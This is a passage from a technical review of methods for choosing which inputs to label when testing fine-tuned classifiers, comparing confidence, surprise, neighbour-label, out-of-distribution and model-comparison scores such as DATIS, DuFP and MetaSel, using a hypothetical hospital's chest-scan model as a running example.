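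In Chen and colleagues' own tests on eight image networks, FAST averaged an APFD of 85.4% on clean data, compared with 83.9% for nearest-neighbour smoothing and 83.0% for plain DeepGini. Its lead was similar on corrupted data but smaller on text and audio, at about one point over DeepGini. For 10,000 inputs, DeepGini took less than five seconds, FAST about two minutes and smoothing about six minutes, so running time is unlikely to determine the choice of method when a radiologist must provide each label.

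### Comparisons from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that these gains are unreliable. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of dataset and network, including text classifiers. They measured the area under the curve of failures found, as a share of the area for a perfect ordering. Over the full lists, the four simple scores and nearest-neighbour smoothing all averaged about 0.88, while random order averaged 0.56.

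The scores differed more at the top of the list. Over the first 500 inputs, maximum probability and smoothing both averaged 0.65 and margin averaged 0.63, but the gaps were larger on datasets with many classes. On one network with 200 classes, margin scored 0.82 and entropy 0.90, but on another network for the same classes, margin was slightly ahead. The hospital could not tell in advance from these results which formula suits its model.

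*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hospital's situation because some of the models it tests are fine-tuned models published by other people. It compares 23 methods in 18 settings, made up of six datasets, each with clean, corrupted and deliberately attacked inputs. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, DeepGini and smoothing 6.3, maximum probability 6.7 and FAST 8.3. The paper's own method, which also uses labelled training data, ranked first.

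The table gives their APFDs, in per cent, for two published BERT language models fine-tuned to classify text and for an image model adapted to 100 classes of photographs.

| Score | News, clean | News, corrupted | Encyclopedia, clean | Encyclopedia, corrupted | Photographs, clean | Photographs, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 85.1 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 86.9 | 86.1 |
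| Margin | 85.0 | 73.0 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Entropy | 85.1 | 73.2 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 85.0 |
| DeepGini | 85.1 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| Smoothing | 84.6 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| FAST | 84.8 | 73.6 | 90.4 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

On the two fine-tuned language models, smoothing did slightly worse than every simple score, and FAST was ahead only on corrupted news. On the clean photographs, FAST scored about six points lower than DeepGini. A faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain this gap, because FAST's lead developer co-wrote the comparison. FAST may need different settings for a large modern image model. A hospital without spare labels for tuning would do better to start with a simple score.

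### How fine-tuning changes confidence

All of these scores depend on the fine-tuned model being less confident where it is more often wrong. This is a weaker requirement than calibration. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 99%, and on 60% of those where its confidence is 90%. It is badly overconfident but still ranks the two groups correctly. Fine-tuning can damage the calibration, the ranking or both.

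*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how well 12 confidence scores rank the outputs of six language models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics. Some scores use the probabilities of the generated words, and others use the agreement between repeated answers. The paper measures how much average quality rises when a user discards the least confident outputs first. After fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better. The original model's results did not predict whether the ranking would improve or worsen.

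Part of this change arises because a pretrained model may not attempt the task at all before fine-tuning, so the comparison is between models that do different things. When *Confident in a Confidence Score* compares the first pass through the fine-tuning data with the last, 110 combinations get worse, but only two of these changes are significant. The study also found that confidence depends partly on how closely an output resembles the fine-tuning data, regardless of the output's quality. In one example, a model correctly answers that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answers that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

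The evidence of harm is clearer for confidence that a language model states in words. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asks models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions that invite common misconceptions. It evaluates these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened this score by 14.7 points. A gentler training method worsened it by 9.1 points, but only those who control the fine-tuning can use that method.

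In image classification, much of the recent evidence concerns CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions and can classify images into categories it knows only by name. Researchers often adapt it by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of numbers attached to the descriptions, and then test it on classes left out of the tuning. For those classes, *M-PFT* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.4 percentage points for the original CLIP and 12.6 points after tuning with CoOp, a widely used method. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found nearly the same figure for CoOp, 12.5 points, and describes the problem as severe overconfidence.

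The amount of training also affects calibration. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked a model throughout fine-tuning and found that calibration was best early on. After that, the calibration error on unseen classes rose as the model's outputs moved further from the original CLIP's, although accuracy changed only gradually. These experiments are a harsher test than the hospital's, because the hospital's three diagnoses all appear in the fine-tuning data. They are most relevant to scans that differ from the 5,000, such as those from the portable machine.

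### Whether the fine-tuning data can repair it

A common fix is to divide every logit by the same number, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on labelled examples. The hospital would have to choose this number using scans it kept out of fine-tuning, since the model may have memorised the rest.

This repair can improve an estimate of the failure rate, but it helps less with choosing scans. It leaves their order unchanged when there are two classes, though it can change the order when there are three. For example, scans A and B both have a maximum probability of 0.50. Halving the logits lowers this to 0.44 for A and 0.41 for B, so B comes first, as with DeepGini. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.55 for A and 0.67 for B, so A comes first, as with margin.

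The correction may also fail on inputs unlike the labelled ones. *M-PFT* tested a method that rescales confidence on the classes left out of tuning. The method reduced one tuned model's calibration error from 6.2 to 4.9 points but raised another's from 3.7 to 5.0, because it overcorrected the second model. The hospital can therefore use its held-back scans to correct confidence on similar scans, but it would need newly labelled scans from the portable machine to check whether the correction works there.

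### Errors made with high confidence

A ranking with a good APFD can still place many failures far down the list. The encyclopedia classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison misclassified about 680 of 70,000 entries. DeepGini's APFD of 90.7% means the average failure was at about position 6,500, far beyond the first 100 entries that a 100-label budget would cover.

The failures near the bottom of the list are the ones the model makes with high confidence. If the chest classifier gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the maximum probability is 0.99, the margin is at least 0.98 and DeepGini is about 0.02. All three scores put the scan near the end of the list, so switching formulas does not help. Smoothing can move the scan up only if the model answers differently on similar scans, and FAST can do so only if the features it removes were supporting the wrong answer.

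The scores can fail badly on images deliberately altered to mislead the network. When Li and colleagues mixed such images with ordinary ones, the APFDs of the four simple scores fell to between 49% and 52% on three of their four image datasets, about the same as random order. Smoothing reached 53% to 58%. But Weiss and Tonella note that DeepGini scored over 98% on attacked digits in its original evaluation. They explain that many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves the correct class with a high probability and makes the error easy to detect. Stronger attacks can push the network well past the point where its answer becomes wrong, which probably explains much of the difference.

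The hospital is more likely to face blurred scans than attacks, but it has the same difficulty finding any error the model makes with high confidence. It could spend part of its labeling budget on a random sample of high-confidence scans. If the model were wrong on 2% of them, 20 labels would have about a one-in-three chance of revealing at least one error. A 95% chance would require 149 labels, which is more than the hospital's entire budget.

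## Experiments on scores that measure familiarity against a reference set

If the chest classifier wrongly calls a blurred scan healthy with 99% confidence, its output looks like the output for any easy scan, but the activity in its internal layers may be unlike anything its training scans produced. Several selection scores measure this difference by comparing each new input with "the training set". For a fine-tuned model, that can mean the fine-tuning data alone or the pretraining data as well, since the model learned from both. The hospital has only its 5,000 fine-tuning scans to use as a reference set.

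### How surprise scores work

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed two surprise scores. Both compare a new input's activations in the model under test, *a*(*x*), with those of every reference example.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the reference examples cluster around the new input. It places a small bell-shaped curve *K* over each reference example *t* and averages the heights of these curves at the new input:

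LSA(*x*) = −log [average over *t* of *K*(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*t*))]

The score is higher when fewer reference examples lie near the new input. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues use only the reference examples that the model assigns to the same class as the new input, because a scan can be ordinary among all scans but unusual for a case of pneumonia.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. Let *t*₁ be the nearest reference example that the model assigns to the same class as *x*:

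DSA(*x*) = (distance from *x* to *t*₁) ÷ (distance from *t*₁ to the nearest reference example of another class)

A high score means the input is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes. Neither score uses true labels, since the model's predictions determine the classes.

Mahalanobis distance surprise adequacy (MDSA), a later variant, needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference activations. The squared distance is (*a*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a*(*x*) − μ). For a single neuron, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If two neurons almost always rise together, an input that activates only one of them gets a high score even if neither value is unusual alone.

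*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) reports that the results of LSA and DSA can depend heavily on which layer the tester chooses, and that their running time grows with the size of the reference set. Weiss and Tonella report that DSA did better than LSA in earlier studies of test prioritisation and fault prediction, but required a lot of computation. A reference set of only 5,000 scans would at least limit the amount of computation.

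Part of the original evidence for these scores comes from a different task than the hospital's. Kim and colleagues used the scores to separate ordinary images from deliberately altered ones, and their best detectors scored 100% on digits and 94.5% on small photographs (chance is 50%). They also warn that an extremely surprising input, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs, may be irrelevant.

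### What changes with a different reference set

Suppose again that the 5,000 fine-tuning scans all came from fixed machines, and another hospital pretrained the model to recognise pneumonia on scans from both fixed and portable machines. The fine-tuned model classifies a new scan from a portable machine as pneumonia, and the tester computes DSA with each reference set.

| Reference set | Distance to nearest same-class example | Distance to nearest other-class example | DSA |
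|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning data | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The second distance is measured from the same-class example, as in the original formula. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) measures it from the new input instead. If that distance is also 4, both versions give the same score.

Both rows use the same scan, model and answer. The scan looks new when the tester uses the fine-tuning data, although the model learned from many scans like it during pretraining. The choice of reference set can therefore change which scans the radiologist reads. For example, a scan from a fixed machine with a DSA of 0.5 against either reference set would rank above the portable scan with the pretraining data and below it with the fine-tuning data.

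Leaving out reference examples can lengthen the distance to the nearest remaining one but never shorten it. A score based on that distance alone can exaggerate how new an input is to a model that learned from both datasets, but it can't understate it. DSA doesn't have this guarantee because it also uses a second distance, which can change too.

The higher score may be warranted, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the model may have lost some of its earlier skill with portable scans. The pretraining data would show what the model learned from, but not how much it has retained. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect inputs unfamiliar only to the fine-tuned model to fail less often than inputs unfamiliar to both the fine-tuned and pretrained models. They give MetaSel a familiarity score called ODIN for each model so that it can use this pattern.

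If the pretraining data consisted of web photographs, the fine-tuning scans would be a better reference set for DSA even if the hospital had access to both. The classifier would assign a diagnosis to every photograph, so DSA could still be computed, but the nearest "pneumonia" example might be a picture of a cloud.

An input can be unlike the fine-tuning data, unlike the pretraining data, or likely to be one the model gets wrong, and these three properties are separate. The following cases assume that the pretraining data came from another hospital with the same diagnoses.

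| New scan | Compared with the fine-tuning data | Compared with the pretraining data | Chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-machine scan with faint signs of two diseases | Similar | Similar | High, because the diagnosis is ambiguous |
| Portable scan | Different | Similar | Low if fine-tuning preserved the earlier skill |
| Scan from a new detector that the hospital included in fine-tuning | Similar | Different | Low if the fine-tuning set had enough examples |
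| Scan of a knee, uploaded by mistake | Different | Different | Certain, because no available answer is correct |

A surprise score computed from the fine-tuning data would miss the ambiguous scan unless it also measured how close the scan was to another class, as DSA partly does. The score would rank the portable scan and the knee near the top, but only the knee is certain to be a failure.

### Using the labels of nearby examples

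DATIS (Distance-Aware Test Input Selection) checks whether the labels of similar reference examples support the model's answer. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) calls it one of the most effective methods based on uncertainty. It works in three steps:

1. Find the *k* reference examples whose activations are closest to those of the new input.
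2. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−squared distance ÷ τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The support for a class is its share of the total weight.
3. Divide the support for the strongest other class by the support for the model's answer. A high result suggests a failure.

Suppose the chest classifier answers "no finding" for a scan with 99% confidence. The ten nearest fine-tuning scans are all about equally far away, and seven are labeled "pneumonia" and three "no finding". The DATIS score is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, which puts the scan near the top of the list, whereas scores based on the output probabilities would put it near the bottom.

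DATIS scores depend only on the relative support for each class. If a portable scan is far from every fine-tuning scan but its ten nearest neighbours all have the label the model predicted, the scan's score is zero, the lowest possible.

DuFP, the method that Li and colleagues propose in their 2026 comparison, adds a measure of distance to address this problem. For each class, it finds the distance *r* from the new input to its *k*th nearest labelled example of that class, with *k* proportional to the size of the class. It then computes two scores from these distances in *d* dimensions:

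- Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. For classes of equal size, it equals (*r* for the predicted class ÷ *r* for the competitor)*ᵈ*.
- Atypicality is the inverse of the density of the predicted class around the input, so it is proportional to (*r* for the predicted class)*ᵈ*.

Suppose an ordinary scan has distances of 1 to its predicted class and 2 to the competitor, while a portable scan has distances of 4 and 8. The two scans are equally ambiguous, but the portable scan is much more atypical. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to between 0 and 1 over the test pool, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

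Li and colleagues chose these weights using a held-out tenth of the training data. The best results usually came from combining the scores, with ambiguity contributing the most. For the image model with 100 classes, the best weight for atypicality was only 0.01. In these experiments, being close to another class was a better sign of failure than being unfamiliar.

### How well these scores find errors

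Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 baselines, 22 of which could rank a whole pool. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. Its average APFD was 4.6% to 7.9% higher, in relative terms, than those of the scores based on output probabilities, including nearest-neighbour smoothing and FAST. Much of this gain came from deliberately attacked images. The average gain over DeepGini was 5.9%, but it would have been about 2% without the attacked versions of three image datasets.

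The results for the two published BERT models are again the most relevant to the hospital. In these tests, the "training set" was the fine-tuning data, which was 120,000 news articles for one model and 560,000 encyclopedia entries for the other. DuFP never used BERT's pretraining corpus. The table gives APFDs in per cent.

| Score | News, clean | News, corrupted | News, attacked | Encyclopedia, clean | Encyclopedia, corrupted | Encyclopedia, attacked |
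|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| MDSA, computed per class | 61.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| DATIS | 81.2 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| DuFP | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

On clean encyclopedia entries, DATIS and DuFP moved the average failure from about position 6,500 of 70,000 to about position 3,000. Fine-tuning data can therefore be a useful reference set without the pretraining data, at least when the pool resembles the fine-tuning data. On corrupted text, which is less like the reference set, DATIS fell below DeepGini for both models, while DuFP stayed one to two points ahead. DATIS may have done worse because it ignores how far away the neighbours are.

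The hospital has far fewer labelled examples than either BERT model had. Li and colleagues expect density estimates to vary more for very small classes, so the method might be less reliable for a diagnosis with only a few dozen scans. If the hospital can't spare any labels for choosing the weights, it would have to reuse 0.8 and 0.2, which Li and colleagues recommend only for familiar types of data with a moderate number of classes.

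The low figures for MDSA probably understate how well surprise scores can perform. Li and colleagues converted the scores into a coverage measure instead of simply ranking inputs from most to least surprising. The measure divides the range of surprise into intervals, and a selection scores higher when it includes inputs from more of them, so unsurprising inputs are included by design. The best surprise score in Weiss and Tonella's test on clothing images did much better, though still worse than the simple scores.

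Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested LSA, DSA, MDSA and DATIS on models fine-tuned for corrupted images, using 92 combinations of model and budget, with budgets from 1% to 10% of the pool. DATIS came second to MetaSel in 27 combinations, and none of the surprise scores came second in any. DATIS was second in nine of the 16 combinations for photographs in 100 classes, but in only one of the 28 for handwritten digits. The digit models had the smallest fine-tuning set, which may have left DATIS with fewer useful neighbours, though the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

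### Measuring distance inside the pretrained model

The hospital can also measure an input's familiarity by comparing it with the fine-tuning data using the pretrained model's activations instead of the fine-tuned model's. This avoids any distortion from fine-tuning and may use distinctions that the model learned from the missing pretraining data.

Experiments on this approach usually test whether a score can detect foreign inputs rather than errors. They mix inputs from the reference distribution with inputs from another dataset and report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

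A perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that the hospital will find many failures. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 scans are portable, and the model is wrong on 50 of those and on 350 of the ordinary scans. A perfect detector of portable scans would put all 500 at the top of the list, so the hospital would find about 10 failures by labeling the first 100 scans, for a TRC of 0.10. If the model were wrong on 300 of the portable scans, the hospital would find about 60.

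In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested the approach on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They measured a text's distance to the nearest reference texts, which requires no labels, or its Mahalanobis distance to the average of each labelled class. With a collection of newsgroup posts as the reference set, the frozen pretrained model scored at least 98.8% against each of seven other text datasets. Fine-tuned versions did worse. Against one of the seven, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, the standard fine-tuned model scored 94.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, while the pretrained model scored 100%.

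The result reversed when the foreign texts came from the same source as the familiar ones. Uppaal and colleagues split a set of news headlines by topic and used some topics as the reference set and the others as foreign inputs. With nearest-neighbour distance, the pretrained model scored 81.6% and the standard fine-tuned model scored 92.5%. With Mahalanobis distance, the scores were 55.0% and 87.7%. The researchers explain that the pretrained model puts all texts from one source into a single cluster, whereas fine-tuning separates them by class. By the same reasoning, the hospital's pretrained model might easily tell a knee from a chest but not an unfamiliar lung disease from a familiar one.

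One of the tests shows why a foreign input isn't necessarily a failure. The familiar texts came from one sentiment dataset and the foreign texts from another with the same two classes, and the pretrained model separated them with an AUROC of 99.6%. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned on one dataset may label much of the other correctly, but this detector would still rank nearly all the foreign texts at the top of the list.

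The approach works better with newer pretrained models. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 pairings of pretrained models and detection tasks in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. Their method needs a frozen pretrained model and unlabelled reference examples. They compared a single Mahalanobis distance, computed without classes, with ReSCOPED, which trains a small extra network to estimate whether an input is typical of its immediate surroundings.

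With the largest version of DINOv3, a family of image models, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 99.1% over six pairs of small-image datasets. Two harder tests used 200 classes of photographs as the reference and images of other, often similar classes as the foreign inputs. On these, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 70.7% with the smallest version and 88.7% with the largest. ReSCOPED rose from 61.4% to 88.2%, so the choice of method mattered much less with the largest version. On a language task, spotting requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle, the Mahalanobis distance scored 79.1% with BERT and 90.3% with the largest Qwen3 model tested. A hospital using a strong pretrained model could therefore start with the simpler Mahalanobis distance, though none of these scores measures how often a downstream classifier was wrong.

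An input's resemblance to the pretraining data can also be a reason for concern. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on 1.2 million photographs and trained only a new last layer to recognise 100 classes of small images. They tested the networks on photographs that resembled the pretraining data but belonged to none of those classes, so any class a network chose would be wrong.

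As a detector, the maximum probability had an AUROC of 80.0% for a network pretrained with labels but 49.2%, about chance, for one pretrained without them. Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretraining without labels scatters the foreign photographs widely in feature space, so some land in regions that the new last layer assigns to one of its 100 classes. The distance to the nearest reference images, measured in the same frozen networks, had an AUROC of 100%.

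That perfect score is probably partly due to image quality, since the familiar images were enlarged from tiny pictures and the foreign ones were not. With ordinary photographs as the reference set, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 96.2% and 98.6%, and for one network the maximum probability scored just as well. For the hospital, the experiment means that similarity to the pretraining data is reassuring only if the model learned the right answer for its current task during pretraining.

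### Comparing likelihoods before and after fine-tuning

A language model offers a way to judge familiarity without storing any reference examples. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities from the pretrained and fine-tuned models:

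score(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) under the pretrained model − log *p*(*x*) under the fine-tuned model

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on legal documents. The pretrained model gives a contract a log-probability of −300 and the fine-tuned model gives it −240. Subtracting the second from the first gives the contract a score of −60. A short recipe gets −200 from the pretrained model and −205 from the fine-tuned one, so it scores 5. The recipe counts as more foreign because its score is higher, although the fine-tuned model gives it a higher probability than the contract. Language models tend to give short texts higher probabilities, and the subtraction largely corrects for this.

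The correction made a large difference when newsgroup posts were the familiar texts and much shorter film-review sentences were the foreign ones. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model's own probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.8%, which means they ranked the two kinds of text in almost exactly the wrong order. Comparing them with the pretrained model's probabilities gave 100%. The comparison also scored above 99% on two sets of requests to virtual assistants. On a third set, with 150 kinds of request, it scored 91.7%, well below the 98.2% of an earlier method that used the labels.

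The method assumes that foreign inputs are still natural language. For spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, the fine-tuned model's own probabilities worked better than the comparison (96.0% to 86.6%).

Short questions were also difficult to separate. Zhang and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics and tried to distinguish competition problems from general yes-or-no questions. Scoring the questions alone gave an AUROC of 13.0%, meaning that the mathematics problems usually scored as less familiar than the general questions. Scoring the model's answers instead raised the AUROC to 61.4%. For a model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answers separated legal questions from the general ones with an AUROC of 88.8%.

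These tests measure where a question came from, not whether the model answered it correctly. Zhang and colleagues do give examples of out-of-domain questions that produced poor answers. When they asked the mathematics model whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it did a needless calculation and answered 30. To use the score to find errors, a tester would still have to label some high-scoring answers to see how many are wrong.

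The method needs word probabilities from both models, and the fine-tuned model must have learned to predict text from the new domain. The hospital's chest classifier gives probabilities for diagnoses, not for the scans themselves, so the hospital cannot use the method on it.

### Reconstructing reference data from the network

Some networks already store a few statistics about their training data. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the mean and variance of their activations during training. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, use these averages to create artificial reference images. Their method, C2IR, needs only the network's weights:

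1. Start with an image of random noise and choose a class.
2. Adjust the pixels until the network assigns the image to that class and its activations match the stored means and variances.
3. Repeat this to produce 2,500 images for each class, and record their average activations in every layer.
4. Score a new input by how far its activations differ from the averages for its predicted class, giving more weight to the layers that had more influence on the class scores while the artificial images took shape.

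Chen, Qu and colleagues tested C2IR on a network trained to recognise ten classes of small photographs. Across seven foreign datasets, its average AUROC was 97.5%, compared with 93.7% for maximum probability. Its AUROC fell to 91.1% when the foreign images were similar photographs from 100 other classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, C2IR detected 94.5% of foreign pictures of house numbers but only 58.9% of those similar photographs. These tests, too, measured how well the method detected foreign inputs, not how well it detected the network's errors.

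The network in these experiments had no separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages. Fine-tuning usually updates the stored averages, so they come to describe a mixture of the pretraining and fine-tuning data, or mainly the fine-tuning data. A hospital that wanted a substitute for the pretraining data would therefore need the averages from the original pretrained weights. If that model had learned from everyday photographs, the reconstructed images would represent its original classes, not the hospital's three diagnoses. Most transformers, including BERT and DINOv3, use a form of normalisation that stores no such averages, so the method cannot reconstruct reference data from them.

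## Experiments that compare the fine-tuned model with other versions of it

Surprise scores compare a new scan with stored scans. The hospital can also compare the fine-tuned model with other versions of it by running the same scan through the pretrained model, checkpoints from its own fine-tuning, or extra copies that it trains for the purpose. It can then send the scans on which these versions disagree to the radiologist first. None of these comparisons needs the pretraining data, but each needs at least one other version of the model, and some also need labelled data that a deployer may not have.

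### How many failures a disagreement reveals

Suppose the pretrained model is another hospital's pneumonia classifier, so both versions choose among the same three diagnoses. The pretrained model would be wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 scans in the pool, and the fine-tuned model is wrong on 400. The scans might divide up like this:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Do the diagnoses differ? | Scans |
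|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 8,850 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 750 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different diagnosis | Yes | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same diagnosis | No | 200 |

The models disagree on 950 scans, and the fine-tuned model is wrong on 200 of those, or 21%. If the radiologist read 100 scans drawn at random from the disagreements, she or he would find about 21 failures, compared with about 4 in 100 scans drawn at random from the whole pool.

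That is an improvement but still a poor use of 100 labels, because most of the disagreements are scans that fine-tuning corrected. This is hard to avoid, because if fine-tuning made the model more accurate, it must have corrected more scans than it broke. The comparison also misses the 200 scans on which both models make the same mistake. A better method would have to distinguish corrections from new errors, which requires more information than a change in the predicted label.

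### What MetaSel measures

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues designed MetaSel to make better use of the comparison. They assume that the two models behave similarly on most inputs and differ mainly where fine-tuning moved the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. They expect errors to be more common there, which is plausible because the model had only the small fine-tuning set from which to learn the new boundary.

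MetaSel uses six kinds of information about each input:

- the pretrained model's logits
- the fine-tuned model's logits
- the difference between the two sets of logits, class by class
- whether the two models choose the same label
- a familiarity score, ODIN, from the pretrained model
- the ODIN score from the fine-tuned model

For the hospital's three diagnoses, this comes to 12 numbers per scan. For a task with 100 classes, it comes to 303.

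Comparing logits can reveal differences between the models that comparing labels would miss. Suppose the pretrained model's logits for a scan are 9, 2 and 1, and the fine-tuned model's are 4, 3.8 and 1. Both models answer "no finding", but fine-tuning has cut its lead over pneumonia from 7 to 0.2, which is a reason to check the scan. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried adding a description of the image from a separate network, but it did not help. They suggest that the logits already contain the useful part of that information.

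ODIN (short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") estimates how familiar an input is to a network without using a reference set:

1. Divide the logits by a large number, apply softmax and take the highest probability.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects that probability, and change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises it.
3. Run the changed image through the network and take the highest probability again, with the same division. This is the score.

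The change in step 2 tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, so a high score suggests a familiar image. When the divisor is very large, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit.

The pretrained model's ODIN score gives the hospital a rough idea of whether a scan resembles the unseen pretraining data, but comparing the scan with the data itself would be more reliable. ODIN uses the network's outputs, so a strange image can get a high score if the network is wrongly confident about it.

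### How MetaSel learns to recognise failures

MetaSel is itself a small neural network, with one convolutional layer followed by two or three fully connected ones. Its output is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the fine-tuned model is wrong. The tester trains it as follows:

1. Start with the labelled fine-tuning data.
2. Add labelled images from the source test set, but only those that the fine-tuned model's ODIN score marks as similar to the new setting. The cutoff is the one that would accept 95% of images that really come from the new setting.
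3. Run both models on every image and record the six kinds of information.
4. Mark each image as a failure if the fine-tuned model gets it wrong, and train MetaSel to predict this mark.

The second step matters because a network makes few errors on the data it was trained on. If the chest classifier were right on 99.5% of its 5,000 fine-tuning scans, MetaSel would have only 25 failures to learn from, and a radiologist might have mislabelled some of those scans. A source test set provides errors on images that neither model trained on.

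In a preliminary study, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that adding the filtered source test images to MetaSel's training data made it significantly more accurate. They also used these images when comparing MetaSel with other methods, so the results apply to testers who have a source test set. A tester without one would probably find fewer failures with the same budget. The ablation study does not measure this difference, because it retrains MetaSel without one or more of its six kinds of input information but keeps the same training images.

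The hospital could make its own substitute by keeping 1,000 of its 5,000 scans out of fine-tuning. At a failure rate of 4%, those scans would contain about 40 failures, all from the right setting. However, this would leave a fifth less data for fine-tuning, and 40 failures may be too few to train even a small network. If so, a simpler formula with two or three inputs would be safer.

### Results on 68 fine-tuned models

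Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran their tests with corrupted images on four tasks: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, photographs in ten classes and photographs in 100 classes. For each fine-tuned model, they applied one of seven corruptions at one of three levels of severity. The corruptions were changes to brightness, saturation or contrast, spatter, two types of noise, and JPEG compression. They compared MetaSel with 11 other methods, including the simple confidence scores, nearest-neighbour smoothing, surprise scores and DATIS.

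They measured each method's TRC with budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the pool. The pools contain 10,000 images, so the smallest budget is 100 labels, the same as the hospital's. They express MetaSel's gain as a share of the remaining headroom:

gain = (MetaSel's TRC − best other TRC) ÷ (1 − best other TRC)

If the best other method has a TRC of 0.80 and MetaSel has 0.86, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. With a budget of 100 labels and at least 100 failures in the pool, MetaSel finds 86 failures instead of 80. The tester then labels 14 correct answers instead of 20, which is 30% fewer.

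Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose this formula because dividing by the other method's TRC could overstate small gains. That is true when the other TRC is below 0.5, but above 0.5 the headroom formula gives the larger percentage. In this example, the ordinary relative gain would be only 7.5%. A headroom gain also doesn't show how many more failures the method found. MetaSel's largest gain at the 1% budget, 75% on JPEG-compressed digits, could mean that wasted labels fell from 4 to 1 or from 40 to 10.

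The table gives the average gains over the best other method in each of the 23 tests at medium severity, as a percentage of headroom.

| Task | 1% budget | 3% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (7 models) | 33 | 41 | 37 | 28 |
| Clothing (7 models) | 42 | 33 | 29 | 20 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (5 models) | 28 | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (4 models) | 6 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
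| All 23 models | 30 | 33 | 33 | 28 |

MetaSel's gain on 100 classes at the 1% budget was small because, in three of those four tests, MetaSel and the best other method both had a TRC at or near 1, which left little or no room for improvement. MetaSel's lowest TRC in the medium-severity tests was 0.61.

These figures come from a demanding comparison, because the best other method varied from test to test and a tester could not have known which one to pick. Meta-model, which compares several retrained copies, was the most frequent runner-up, placing second in 43 of the 92 combinations of model and budget. DATIS was next, followed by nearest-neighbour smoothing with 15. A simple confidence score was the runner-up in only six, all on digits. Against Meta-model alone, MetaSel's average gain was between 33% and 46%, depending on the budget. The gains were similar under milder and stronger corruption.

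MetaSel's running time is not a serious obstacle. For the largest network, it took about 15 minutes to train and less than five minutes to rank the pool. Ranking the digits took ten seconds. The simple scores took about 26 seconds on the largest network, but even five minutes of ranking is far less time than a radiologist would need to read 100 scans.

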